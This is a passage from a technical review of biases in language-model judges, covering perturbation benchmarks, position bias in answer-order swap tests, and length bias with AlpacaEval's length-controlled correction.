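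The remaining three tests leave the answers unchanged. One swaps their order, and another adds a claim that most people prefer the worse answer. The third inserts "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the answers, so that the second looks like a correction of the first.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs and those with identity statements. Zhou and colleagues kept a pair only if Gemini still agreed with the original human choice, which left 4,504 items. They tested 11 judges that write out a verdict and seven reward models, which output only a score. They tested the reward models on nine of the twelve biases.

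The main metric is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. It ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B V2.0, a small model trained for judging. Two reward models were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%, but had sensitivity rates of 11.4% and 23.3%.

The sensitivity rate leaves out verdicts that change from wrong to correct. The flip rate counts changes in both directions, and the rise in error rate subtracts one from the other:

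flip rate = (correct to wrong + wrong to correct) / all items

rise in error rate = (correct to wrong − wrong to correct) / all items

Applied to the counts from JudgeBiasBench, the three metrics give quite different impressions.

| Judge | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Flip rate | Bias sensitivity rate | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,087 | 118 | 26.8% | 35.2% | 21.5 points |
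| DeepSeek-R1 | 444 | 222 | 14.8% | 11.8% | 4.9 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 384 | 291 | 15.0% | 10.2% | 2.1 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 288 | 243 | 17.7% | 11.4% | 1.5 points |

The last three judges have similar sensitivity rates, but DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose more than three times as much as that of Skywork, a reward model. Ordinary variation between runs is enough to produce a sensitivity rate above zero, because some correct verdicts change whenever a test is repeated. It would not raise the error rate on average, because two runs of the same test are interchangeable, so changes from right to wrong should balance changes from wrong to right.

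Zhou and colleagues checked that balance with McNemar's test, which gives the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the one observed if both directions were equally likely. The probability was 0.001 or less for 17 of the 18 judges and 0.056 for the Skywork model, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But Skywork's result combines nine biases and can hide a strong one. Its sensitivity rate was 20.4% for attractive formatting and 3.6% for cited authority.

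A rise in errors does not prove that the judge favours the added feature, because an edit that makes the answers harder to compare will also cause mistakes. Adding the feature to the better answer, as CALM did with emotional tone, helps to separate these explanations. The judge should then make fewer mistakes if it favours the feature, and more if the edit has made the answers harder to compare.

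### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

CALM and JudgeBiasBench can find only the biases that their designers thought to test. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automate the search for others. They start with seven known biases and use a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, as a "teacher". The search then repeats a cycle of up to four rounds:

1. The teacher rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to display a bias from the list.
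2. The judge compares the pairs and explains its choices.
3. Where the judge was wrong, it explains its faulty reasoning further, which tends to bring out more mistakes.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes new biases and merges duplicates.
5. The teacher applies each proposed bias to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, the benchmark with labels for objective correctness. A bias joins the list if the judge's error rate rises.

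The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. One was "novelty bias", a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. On average, the accepted biases raised error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 points. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

The threshold for accepting a bias is low, because any rise in the error rate counts. Lai and colleagues used a version of JudgeBench with 620 pairs. If an edit changed 30% of the verdicts in random directions, the error rate would typically move up or down by about 2 points, and roughly half of such edits would pass. The average rise is also somewhat inflated, since it includes only edits that passed on the same data.

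The number of biases found is not a simple measure of how biased a judge is. Lai and colleagues found 48 biases in Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters, 27 at 7 billion and 19 at 14 billion, and concluded that stronger models judge more stably. But the search gets its candidates from the judge's mistakes, and weaker judges make more mistakes. Searching more data also raised the count. For Mistral 7B, one round found 12 biases in a quarter of a dataset and 27 in the whole dataset.

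The search is most useful for generating hypotheses. A neutral paraphrase of the same answers would be a stricter baseline than the original text, because it would show how many errors rewriting alone causes.

### Rewrites that alter quality

Most of these tests use a language model to make the edits, and the model sometimes changes more than it was told to. Five people checked CALM's rewrites, deciding by majority vote whether each contained only the intended bias, and found an additional, unintended bias in 7.2% of the padded answers. GPT-4o changed only 2.3% of its verdicts on padded answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 4.8%. Faulty edits were therefore common enough to account for every changed verdict by these two judges, although nobody reported whether the verdicts changed on the answers with faulty edits.

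Some edits change an answer's quality even when the rewriter follows instructions. In one of CALM's examples, the question is whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page running from "lever" to "litter". The angry version of the better answer includes a remark that this is common sense and ends with "Get it right!" Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to the other answer because of the tone. A person might reasonably do the same, so it is debatable whether this is a bias.

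The example also contains an error that the judge missed. Both answers correctly say no, but they place "laughter" after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever". Claude called the explanation accurate, and that part of its assessment is a judging error in Zhou and colleagues' terms.

BiasScope's edits were supposed to leave wrong answers wrong. Lai and colleagues had another model check whether the two answers in each pair were equivalent. The model marked 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones as equivalent, so rewriting apparently turned about 2% of wrong answers into correct ones. They consider this far too small to explain their results. It is well below the average rise of 6.9 points, but harder to dismiss when compared with the smallest rise, 4.5 points.

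Faulty edits also become more common when a test keeps only the items that mislead a judge. Lai and colleagues built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, by making 6,200 rewritten pairs and keeping the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both orders. Human reviewers then removed 163 of these (12%) because both answers had the same outcome. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of the remaining 1,178 pairs. All of those pairs had already misled Qwen3-32B, so GPT-4o's error rate on them does not measure how often the edits mislead judges in general.

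JudgeBiasBench's filter creates the opposite problem. If Gemini 2.5 Pro picks the padded answer in a pair, Zhou and colleagues discard the pair on the assumption that the rewrite may have changed which answer is better. But Gemini might have picked it because of its own length bias, in which case the filter removes a pair that triggered the bias. The filter kept only 291 of the 500 length pairs. Some of the discarded pairs reflect ordinary disagreement, since strong judges differed from people on about a fifth to a quarter of the unfiltered pairs before any edit. The filter probably makes the benchmark understate biases that other judges share with Gemini.

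Selecting pairs that Gemini still judges correctly after the edit favours pairs that the edit happened to make easier. This may also explain why Skywork corrected 243 of its earlier mistakes. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because a reward model should give the same text the same score every time.

Human review can catch faulty edits, but it takes work. For AgentHarm, Dev and colleagues had to correct 14 of the 16 records that were meant to violate the criteria, mainly because the rewriting model's safety training interfered with the edits. Only two of the 16 records meant to satisfy the criteria needed changes.

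Simple mechanical edits reduce the need for such checks. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) pads a good answer by repeating some of its sentences, so the longer version contains nothing new and is worse by construction. Other edits drop sentences, change numbers or remove names. The original is then the correct choice, and no human vote is needed. This approach detects only crude failures, and an edit can leave the answer unchanged. If an answer contains no numbers, for example, an edit that changes numbers produces two identical texts.

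### Edits that change several features at once

Even when quality stays fixed, a test can make the wrong feature look responsible for a judge's change. When the rewriting model padded answer B about vectors, it also added a chatty tone ("ya know?") and a reminder that two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. If a judge switched to the padded version, one of these additions might be the reason, not length. The version with the invented citation, as printed, also lacks B's closing sentence, "So the answer is 11."

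Length is the hardest feature to hold constant, because adding almost anything makes an answer longer. Lai and colleagues tested how much it mattered by cutting rewritten answers back to roughly their original length. They used two judges and RewardBench, the benchmark of preferred and rejected answers:

| Wrong answer shown to the judge | Llama 3.1 8B's error rate | Mistral 7B's error rate |
|---|---|---|
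| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Rewritten to show various biases | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| The same rewrite, cut to length | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Padded only | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Padded, then cut to length | 24.6% | 29.9% |

The rewrites raised the error rates by 21.5 and 20.0 points. Shortening the rewrites reduced these increases to 3.0 and 1.4 points, which suggests that length caused a large part of the effect. Lai and colleagues stress that length was not the only cause, because errors stayed above the original level.

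Cutting answers is a flawed control because it removes the end, which may contain the biased material or the conclusion, and so makes the wrong answer easier to reject. The padded answers give some idea of this effect, since cutting them pushed errors below the original level. Compared with the cut padded answers, the rewrites still added 3.3 and 6.2 points. It would be better to ask the rewriter for an answer of the same length as the original, or to compare each rewrite with a neutral one of equal length.

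JudgeBiasBench limits length differences by excluding pairs in which the worse answer is more than twice as long as the better one, except when it tests length itself. The remaining differences can still be considerable. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers, so a changed verdict may also result from adding the feature to one, removing it from the other, or both.

### Typing errors that look like bias

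Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, found that typing errors can push a judge's verdicts in one direction, rather than only making them less consistent. They studied judges used to detect social bias, meaning stereotypes about groups of people. In one of their items, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. The judge classifies a model's response as pointing to the first person, the second or neither. Ryu and colleagues count a verdict for either person as a finding of bias.

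In one perturbation test, researchers added typos, informal spellings, missing punctuation or a combination of these to 3,822 responses, then compared each judge's verdicts on the noisy and clean text. At a noise level close to that of real messages, Gemma 4 12B changed between 0.7% and 1.8% of its verdicts and Llama 3.1 8B between 4.3% and 12.3%, depending on the type of noise. GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its verdicts whatever the type, which may partly reflect ordinary variation.

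Three of the four judges changed their verdicts significantly more often in one direction than the other. In the most extreme case, verdicts moved from neutral to biased 120 times as often as from biased to neutral. The judges called only 50% to 57% of the clean responses neutral, so having more neutral verdicts to change does not explain the imbalance. The imbalance was closer to zero in the more robust judges.

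A judge of this kind could rate a system that imitates casual messages as more prejudiced than one that writes tidy prose, even if both express the same views. A perturbation test can go wrong in the same way if the rewriter adds slang or spelling mistakes along with the feature under test.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must understand the whole response to reach a neutral verdict, while a single surviving fragment, such as a name, can trigger a finding of bias. The noise may also obscure the words that make a response neutral. In one of their examples, the combined noise at full strength turns "don't have" into "donh havf", obscuring the negation that made the response neutral. The researchers designed their edits to preserve meaning but did not check each edited response. Some of the new verdicts may therefore be reasonable readings of damaged text, especially at high noise levels.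 Repeating the test with negations intact would show how much of the imbalance comes from damage to them.

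## Preference for the first or second answer shown

Swapping the order of two answers avoids most of the problems with edited text, because neither answer changes. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the flip rate is how often its verdict changes.

A second figure, the lean, shows which position the judge favors. It is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot in both orders, minus the share on which it picks the second slot in both orders. Suppose two judges each have a flip rate of 20%. One picks the first slot both times on 10% of pairs and the second slot both times on another 10%, so it has no overall lean. The other does so on 19% and 1%, a lean of 18 points. Only the second judge gives an advantage to a system that is shown first more often than its rivals.

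Some verdicts also change at random, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) calculates how many reversals this can explain. If a judge prefers one answer and picks it with probability *p* each time, its choices in the two orders differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If it ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability *q*, they differ with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. A reversal rate well above half suggests position bias, while a lower rate could have either cause. By this calculation, a Gemma judge in the study picked the first slot about 88% of the time, which implies that its choice changed on about 79% of pairs.

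Agreement rates hide this behaviour. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that if one answer is correct and the judge changes its choice of answer when the order is reversed, the judge is right in exactly one of the two orders. If the order is random, its accuracy on such pairs averages 50%, the same as a coin toss.

### Two demonstrations from 2023

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, which produced 80 pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

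| Judge | Consistent in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The remaining outputs were in the wrong format. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, but the judges could have called a tie.

The researchers then renamed the assistants in the prompt to separate the effect of an answer's position from that of its label. GPT-4's results barely changed. With the new names, Claude v1 favoured the first answer in only 11% of pairs and the second in 29%, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

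Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed that the order of two systems' answers could decide which system the judge rated higher. They compared Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, with ChatGPT and with Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model, on 80 questions. They asked the judge to score both answers from 1 to 10 in a single reply and not to let their order affect its judgment.

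| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's wins when first | Vicuna's wins when second | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |

With ChatGPT as the judge, moving Vicuna's answer from first to second raised its wins over ChatGPT from 2 to 66. GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca, swapping the order changed four verdicts, but Vicuna's win rate stayed the same because the changes cancelled out.

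ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, which strongly favoured the first answer in Zheng and colleagues' test and the second in this one. The tests used different prompts and answers, so a judge's preference in one setting is a poor predictor of its preference in another.

### Fifteen judges and two benchmarks

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran swap tests on 15 judges in a third study called *Judging the Judges*, which is unrelated to the other two. They used MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software development tasks, and three measures:

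- **Repetition stability** is the average share of identical repeated trials that give the judge's most common choice.
- **Position consistency** is the share of pairs on which the judge makes the same choice in both orders, or 100% minus the flip rate.
- **Preference fairness** shows the direction of the changes. It runs from −1, if the judge always picks the first slot, to 1, if it always picks the second.

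If *f* pairs favour the first slot and *s* favour the second, the unscaled formula for preference fairness is s × s/(s + f) − f × f/(s + f), which simplifies to s − f. Preference fairness is therefore the lean, rescaled and with the sign reversed.

| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
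| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost equally consistent on DevBench, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to prefer the second answer shown and GPT-4o the first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench but a clear one on DevBench.

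Random variation explains only part of these results. GPT-4's repetition stability on MT-Bench was 0.97 over three trials, so two identical trials would differ about 6% of the time. Swapping the order of the answers changed 18% of its verdicts, and those changes favoured the two slots almost equally. GPT-4 seems to have favoured the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, and a single figure for the judge averages these preferences together.

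Shi and colleagues found that position matters most when the answers are close in quality. They compared each system with a fixed baseline and measured the quality gap as the distance of the system's win rate from 50%. The larger the gap, the more often the judge chose the same answer in both orders. Part of this pattern comes from the measure, because they counted each inconsistent pair as half a win. A judge that changed every verdict when the answers were swapped would put every system at exactly 50%, and a large gap is possible only if most verdicts are consistent.

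Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, because they chose answers to control how close each pair was in quality. In their easier set, six models of very different ability answered each question. In the harder set, all six answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts in the two orders conflicted on 7% of the easier pairs and 25% of the harder ones, and GPT-5-Chat's on 14% and 44%. Human verdicts conflicted on 14.5% and 33%, but a different person judged each order, so these figures include disagreement between people.

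### Measurements from 2026

Newer judges still show large order effects when the answers are close. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of chatbot replies that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Swapping the order of the replies changed 31% of verdicts on average, and 24% for the most consistent judge. These figures include changes between a win and a tie.

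*MEDit-Bench* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to compare videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human edit won 55.6% of comparisons when it came first and 20.2% when it came second, a difference of about 35 points. Repeated runs in the same order still agreed 83% to 87% of the time. To compare the judge with people, the researchers put the human edit first every time and took a majority vote over three runs, which does not remove the advantage of being shown first.

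Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimate the strength of a judge's lean separately from the quality of the answers. In their model, *θ* is A's advantage over B in the judge's view, and *β* is the pull of the first slot:

log-odds of picking A over B when A comes first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds of picking A over B when B comes first = 2θ − 2β

Adding the two lines removes β, and subtracting them removes θ. With only one order, we can't distinguish the effect of a strong answer from that of a favourable position. Zhang and colleagues applied the model to three judges of text summaries. The third column below gives the chance that each judge picks the second of two equally good answers, excluding ties.

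| Judge | Estimated β | Picks the second of two equal answers | First slot both times | Second slot both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.11 | 55% | 38 pairs | 68 pairs |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.57 | 76% | 27 pairs | 273 pairs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% | 1 pair | 794 pairs |

All three judges favour the second answer, though to very different degrees. Their order effects therefore cannot cancel out when the judges work together, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that they do. DeepSeek seems more likely to have a small bias than none, because a split of 68 to 38 would be unlikely if position had no effect. Zhang and colleagues describe it as effectively unaffected by position because the range of plausible values for its bias includes zero.

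Other judges, such as Gemma and Gemini 3 Pro, leaned towards the first answer. The evidence for GPT-4o mini conflicts. Yagubyan reports that it favoured "A", described as the first answer, on 21 of 29 questions, but the study shuffled the order of the answers, so it is unclear whether "A" means the first position or one particular answer.

### Possible causes

Zheng and colleagues suspected that this bias comes from the training data or the left-to-right design of language models, but tested neither. A left-to-right model treats the two positions differently because it processes the second answer with the first in its context, but not the reverse. This does not explain why some judges favour the first answer and others the second. Something else, such as training or the prompt, must influence which position a judge favours.

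Shi and colleagues cite later methods that eliminate position bias by changing how a model encodes position and how its attention links earlier and later text. These results show that the architecture is involved, but they do not rule out training as a cause, because removing information about the order of the answers would remove the preference even if training had produced it. The methods require access to a model's internals, which outside users of closed models do not have.

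Two findings show more directly that the prompt matters. Renaming the assistants reversed Claude v1's position preference. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), which uses a model to detect stereotypes in chatbot replies, the judge often chose the same letter after the replies were swapped. Which letter it favoured depended on the prompt's wording and the feature it was looking for.

Unclear criteria may also make a judge easier to sway. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write grading criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, its inconsistency fell by 16%. Most of the inconsistency remained, so shifting criteria explain at most part of it. Answer length explains even less, since Shi and colleagues found only a very weak relationship between length and position bias.

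### Judging both orders

The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict, as Zheng and colleagues did on MT-Bench. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) uses this rule to compare two systems that write empathetic replies. The rule doubles the number of judge calls, in this case to 1,000 for 500 items.

Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 1,000 questions in both orders.

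| The judge's two choices | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 350 | Win for A |
| B both times | 250 | Win for B |
| First slot both times | 300 | Tie |
| Second slot both times | 100 | Tie |

With each tie worth half a win, A's win rate is (350 + 200) / 1,000, or 55%. Averaging the two orders gives the same result, because A wins 65% of comparisons when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. But the final results alone do not show that the judge changed 40% of its verdicts when the order was swapped, or that it favoured the first slot by 20 points. The 400 ties look the same as 400 pairs that the judge rated equal.

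The rule can also hide differences in quality. If people agree with the judge's consistent verdicts but prefer A in 60% of the conflicting pairs, A's true win rate is 59%, not 55%. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination* also records a tie when an answer wins in one order and ties in the other, although the two verdicts together favour that answer. Leaving out ties, as in the 85% agreement figure for MT-Bench, would hide the conflicting pairs altogether.

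Some alternatives keep more information. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* uses the probabilities the judge assigns to each verdict. Suppose a judge gives reply 1 a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. Reply 2 gets 0.2 and 0.6 in the same two runs, and a tie gets 0.1 in both. The method takes the lower probability for each outcome and rescales the three to add up to 1. This gives 0.50 for reply 1, 0.33 for reply 2 and 0.17 for a tie, whereas the standard rule would record only a tie.

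Wang and colleagues average the scores from both orders. With three judgments in each order, GPT-4 matched the majority of three human labels on 62.5% of questions, compared with 60.9% for six judgments in a single, randomly chosen order. On 80 questions, the difference is about one question. A single score given before the explanation matched on 52.7%, so the larger gain came from having GPT-4 explain its reasoning before scoring and from averaging several judgments.

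In *Split and Merge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) cut both answers into segments and alternated them in the prompt, which raised GPT-3.5's consistency from 78% to 89% when it chose a winner directly. But their program retries with different cuts if the first two verdicts conflict, so the extra attempt may account for some of the gain. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% by adding three example judgments to the prompt, but warned that consistent verdicts could still be wrong.

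### Why both systems need equal time in each slot

Suppose a system's win rate would be *w* without any position bias. Coming first adds *d* to it, and coming second subtracts *d*. If the system comes first in a share *f* of its comparisons, then

measured win rate = w + d(2f − 1)

The bias cancels only when f is one half, which makes the last term zero. For example, if w is 48%, d is 10 points and the system comes first 70% of the time, its measured win rate is 52%, so it appears to win a comparison it narrowly lost.

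Randomizing the order also works when there are enough comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, a system will usually be shown first between 47% and 53% of the time, which limits the error in this example to about 0.6 points. With 100, the error can easily reach 2 points.

Each pair of systems needs to be shown equally often in both orders. If order is balanced only across all of a system's comparisons, its win rate can still be biased when its opponents differ in strength. Suppose a system beats a weak opponent 95% of the time in either slot, and beats an equal opponent 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. If it faces each opponent equally often, but always comes first against the weak one and second against the equal one, it appears in each slot half the time and wins 67.5% of its comparisons. With both orders balanced for each opponent, it would win 72.5%.

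*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of leaderboard reliability, put the reference answer before the candidate's in every comparison. It acknowledges that a position preference would therefore not average out. If the preference affected all candidates equally, their ranking might not change, but their win rates against the reference would still be wrong.

Showing each answer first exactly half the time preserves which system is ahead, but not the size of its lead. Suppose a judge would prefer an answer 88% of the time without an order effect, but has Claude Haiku 4.5's estimated lean toward the second answer. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the preferred answer wins about 6% of comparisons when it comes first and almost 100% when it comes second. The average is 53%, which makes a large advantage look small.

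*DIAL* (Cai, Fan et al., 2026) avoids this distortion by adding an order term to the Bradley–Terry model. For each judge, the model adds an amount *b* to the log-odds that the system shown first wins, and it estimates *b* together with the systems' strengths. This can work even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A. The differences in strength cancel, so the three log-odds add up to 3*b*. The estimate then depends on the model's assumption that each system has one strength and the order effect is constant.

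Cai and colleagues tested the approach with five order-sensitive judges on three sets of human votes. When only 5% of the comparisons had their order swapped, a fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting new human votes, while the fits with an order term stayed stable.

### Scoring one answer at a time

A judge that sees only one answer cannot favour it for coming before another. Giving each answer its own score is not enough if both appear in the same prompt. Wang and colleagues' judges scored answers this way, and order still affected the results. A judge that marks several answers in one conversation might have a similar problem, because earlier answers stay in view.

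The grading criteria, the possible marks and any reference solution also appear in some order in the prompt. A judge that favours a particular letter in pairwise comparisons might also favour a particular option when it marks a single answer. Shuffling the options would test for this. If every system is graded with the same prompt, this bias would often shift all their scores in the same direction, but it could change the ranking if it mainly affects borderline answers.

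Switching to single scores also changes verdicts for reasons other than order. Of the 13 judges that Feng and colleagues tested, GPT-5-Chat had single scores that most closely matched its pairwise verdicts, and the two agreed on 78% of the easier pairs but only 42% of the harder ones.

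## Preference for longer answers

Scoring answers one at a time removes the effect of order, but a judge can still give a longer answer a higher score. Sometimes the higher score is deserved, because the longer answer covers more of the question or explains a step that the shorter one skips. Length bias is the part of the preference that such improvements do not justify, so measuring it requires independent evidence of which answer is better.

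*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o mini's choices with human labels on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 answer pairs. In the Natural subset, the judge picked the longer answer 55% of the time and the labels favoured it 56% of the time, so there is no sign of length bias. In the Neighbor subset, where the designers made the worse answers superficially attractive, the judge picked the longer answer 40% of the time, but the labels favoured it only 13% of the time.

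Ordinary mistakes would produce an excess similar to those 27 points even without a length bias, because when the shorter answer is nearly always right, almost every mistake favours the longer one. GPT-4o mini agreed with the labels on 58% of the Neighbor pairs. If its mistakes had nothing to do with length, it would still have picked the longer answer about 44% of the time. Perturbation tests of length can give clearer evidence of bias.

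### Repeated lists and requests for detail

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information. They put the reworded list in front of the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two. All three judges called a tie when the two answers were identical.

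With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 28%. The test also detects only a preference for repetition, so a judge could pass it and still favor answers that are longer for other reasons.

Results from AlpacaEval suggest that GPT-4 models preferred longer answers when used as judges. On this leaderboard, GPT-4 Turbo compares each system's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers from the same model. AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because they had found a similar preference in human votes. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked several systems either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information.

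| System | Win rate when asked to be brief | Ordinary prompt | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |

GPT-4 Turbo's answers were compared with its own ordinary answers, and one sentence in the prompt changed its win rate by 41 points. Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 had nearly equal win rates with the ordinary prompt, but Claude would have led by about 9 points if it alone had been asked for detail.

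These figures do not show how much of the movement was bias, because asking for brevity or detail can also change how much useful material an answer contains.

### AlpacaEval's length correction

Dubois and colleagues tried to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that system m beats baseline b = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ

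The first term is the difference in general strength between the two systems. In the second, *ΔL* is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, and *φ* is the strength of the length effect for this pair of systems. The tanh function flattens large differences, so its value is 0.76 when m's answer is one standard deviation longer and only 0.96 when it is two. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction (*γ*), which may affect the two systems differently (*ψ*).

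To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. Suppose a system's strength term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and its answer to an instruction of neutral difficulty is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The log-odds are −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.21, which gives a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 40%.

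The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 systems, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than Arena voters did. The corrected scores may still favor long answers, because those voters may like them too.

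The regression has no direct measure of quality, so it can also remove credit that a fuller answer deserves. It has trouble with unusual length patterns too. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a system always writes more than the baseline, the data include no comparisons at equal length, so they cannot show how the system would do in one.

A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting a system's weak answers to a few characters, because the regression would then attribute their losses to shortness. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

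### Padding and elaboration

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that judges prefer longer answers mainly because those answers contain more information. Their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compared its own standard answers with altered ones. Answers repeated three times lost to the originals more often than they won, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated details. Detailed answers beat standard ones, which beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for rich detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%.

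These results are good evidence that the judge was not simply counting words, but weaker evidence that it was right to prefer the longer answers. Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard a text is to predict from the question. Useful facts make a text less predictable, but so do needless or invented ones.

Xu and colleagues tested elaboration that added no content. GPT-4o mini preferred the elaborated answer in 100% of pairs, but it penalised padding with obvious filler. A judge can apparently penalise crude padding and still reward text that only looks substantial. This would explain how GPT-4 could pass the repeated-list test while GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on AlpacaEval changed so much with length. A test based on crude padding can therefore find no length bias, or even a preference for brevity, in a judge that consistently rewards empty elaboration.

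Text that a tester considers empty may still help a reader, so human votes are a useful check. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model lengthen answers to 100 Chatbot Arena questions and then shorten the long versions, so that each pair compared two rewrites rather than a rewrite and an original. Three people voted on each pair. The study tested vagueness, jargon, flattery and list formatting in a similar way.

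The tested models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. That figure alone does not establish a bias, because the longer versions sometimes added information. In one example, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise recommended 30 minutes a day and mentioned the stress hormone cortisol. A comparison with human judgments is more informative. The three prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, departed most from the human majority on length and vagueness.

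People can also check the edits, as they did with CALM's rewrites. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three annotators compared each of 250 lengthened answers with its original and rated it on a five-point scale from much worse to much better.

### Weak and strong judges

Judges also differ widely in how much they reward elaboration. Xu and colleagues combined true and false statements into sets of 30 answers to a factual question. Every answer in a set had the same number of statements, and exactly five answers had only true ones. Independently of accuracy, the researchers added authoritative-sounding clauses with no content to some answers. Fifteen judges compared every pair in both orders.

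The second column below shows the chance, calculated from each judge's estimated preference, that it picks the elaborated version of two equally accurate answers, ignoring order. The last column shows the share of the five fully accurate answers that were in the judge's top five.

| Judge | Picks the elaborated answer | Accurate answers in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 60% |
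| GPT-4o mini | 73% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53% | 100% |
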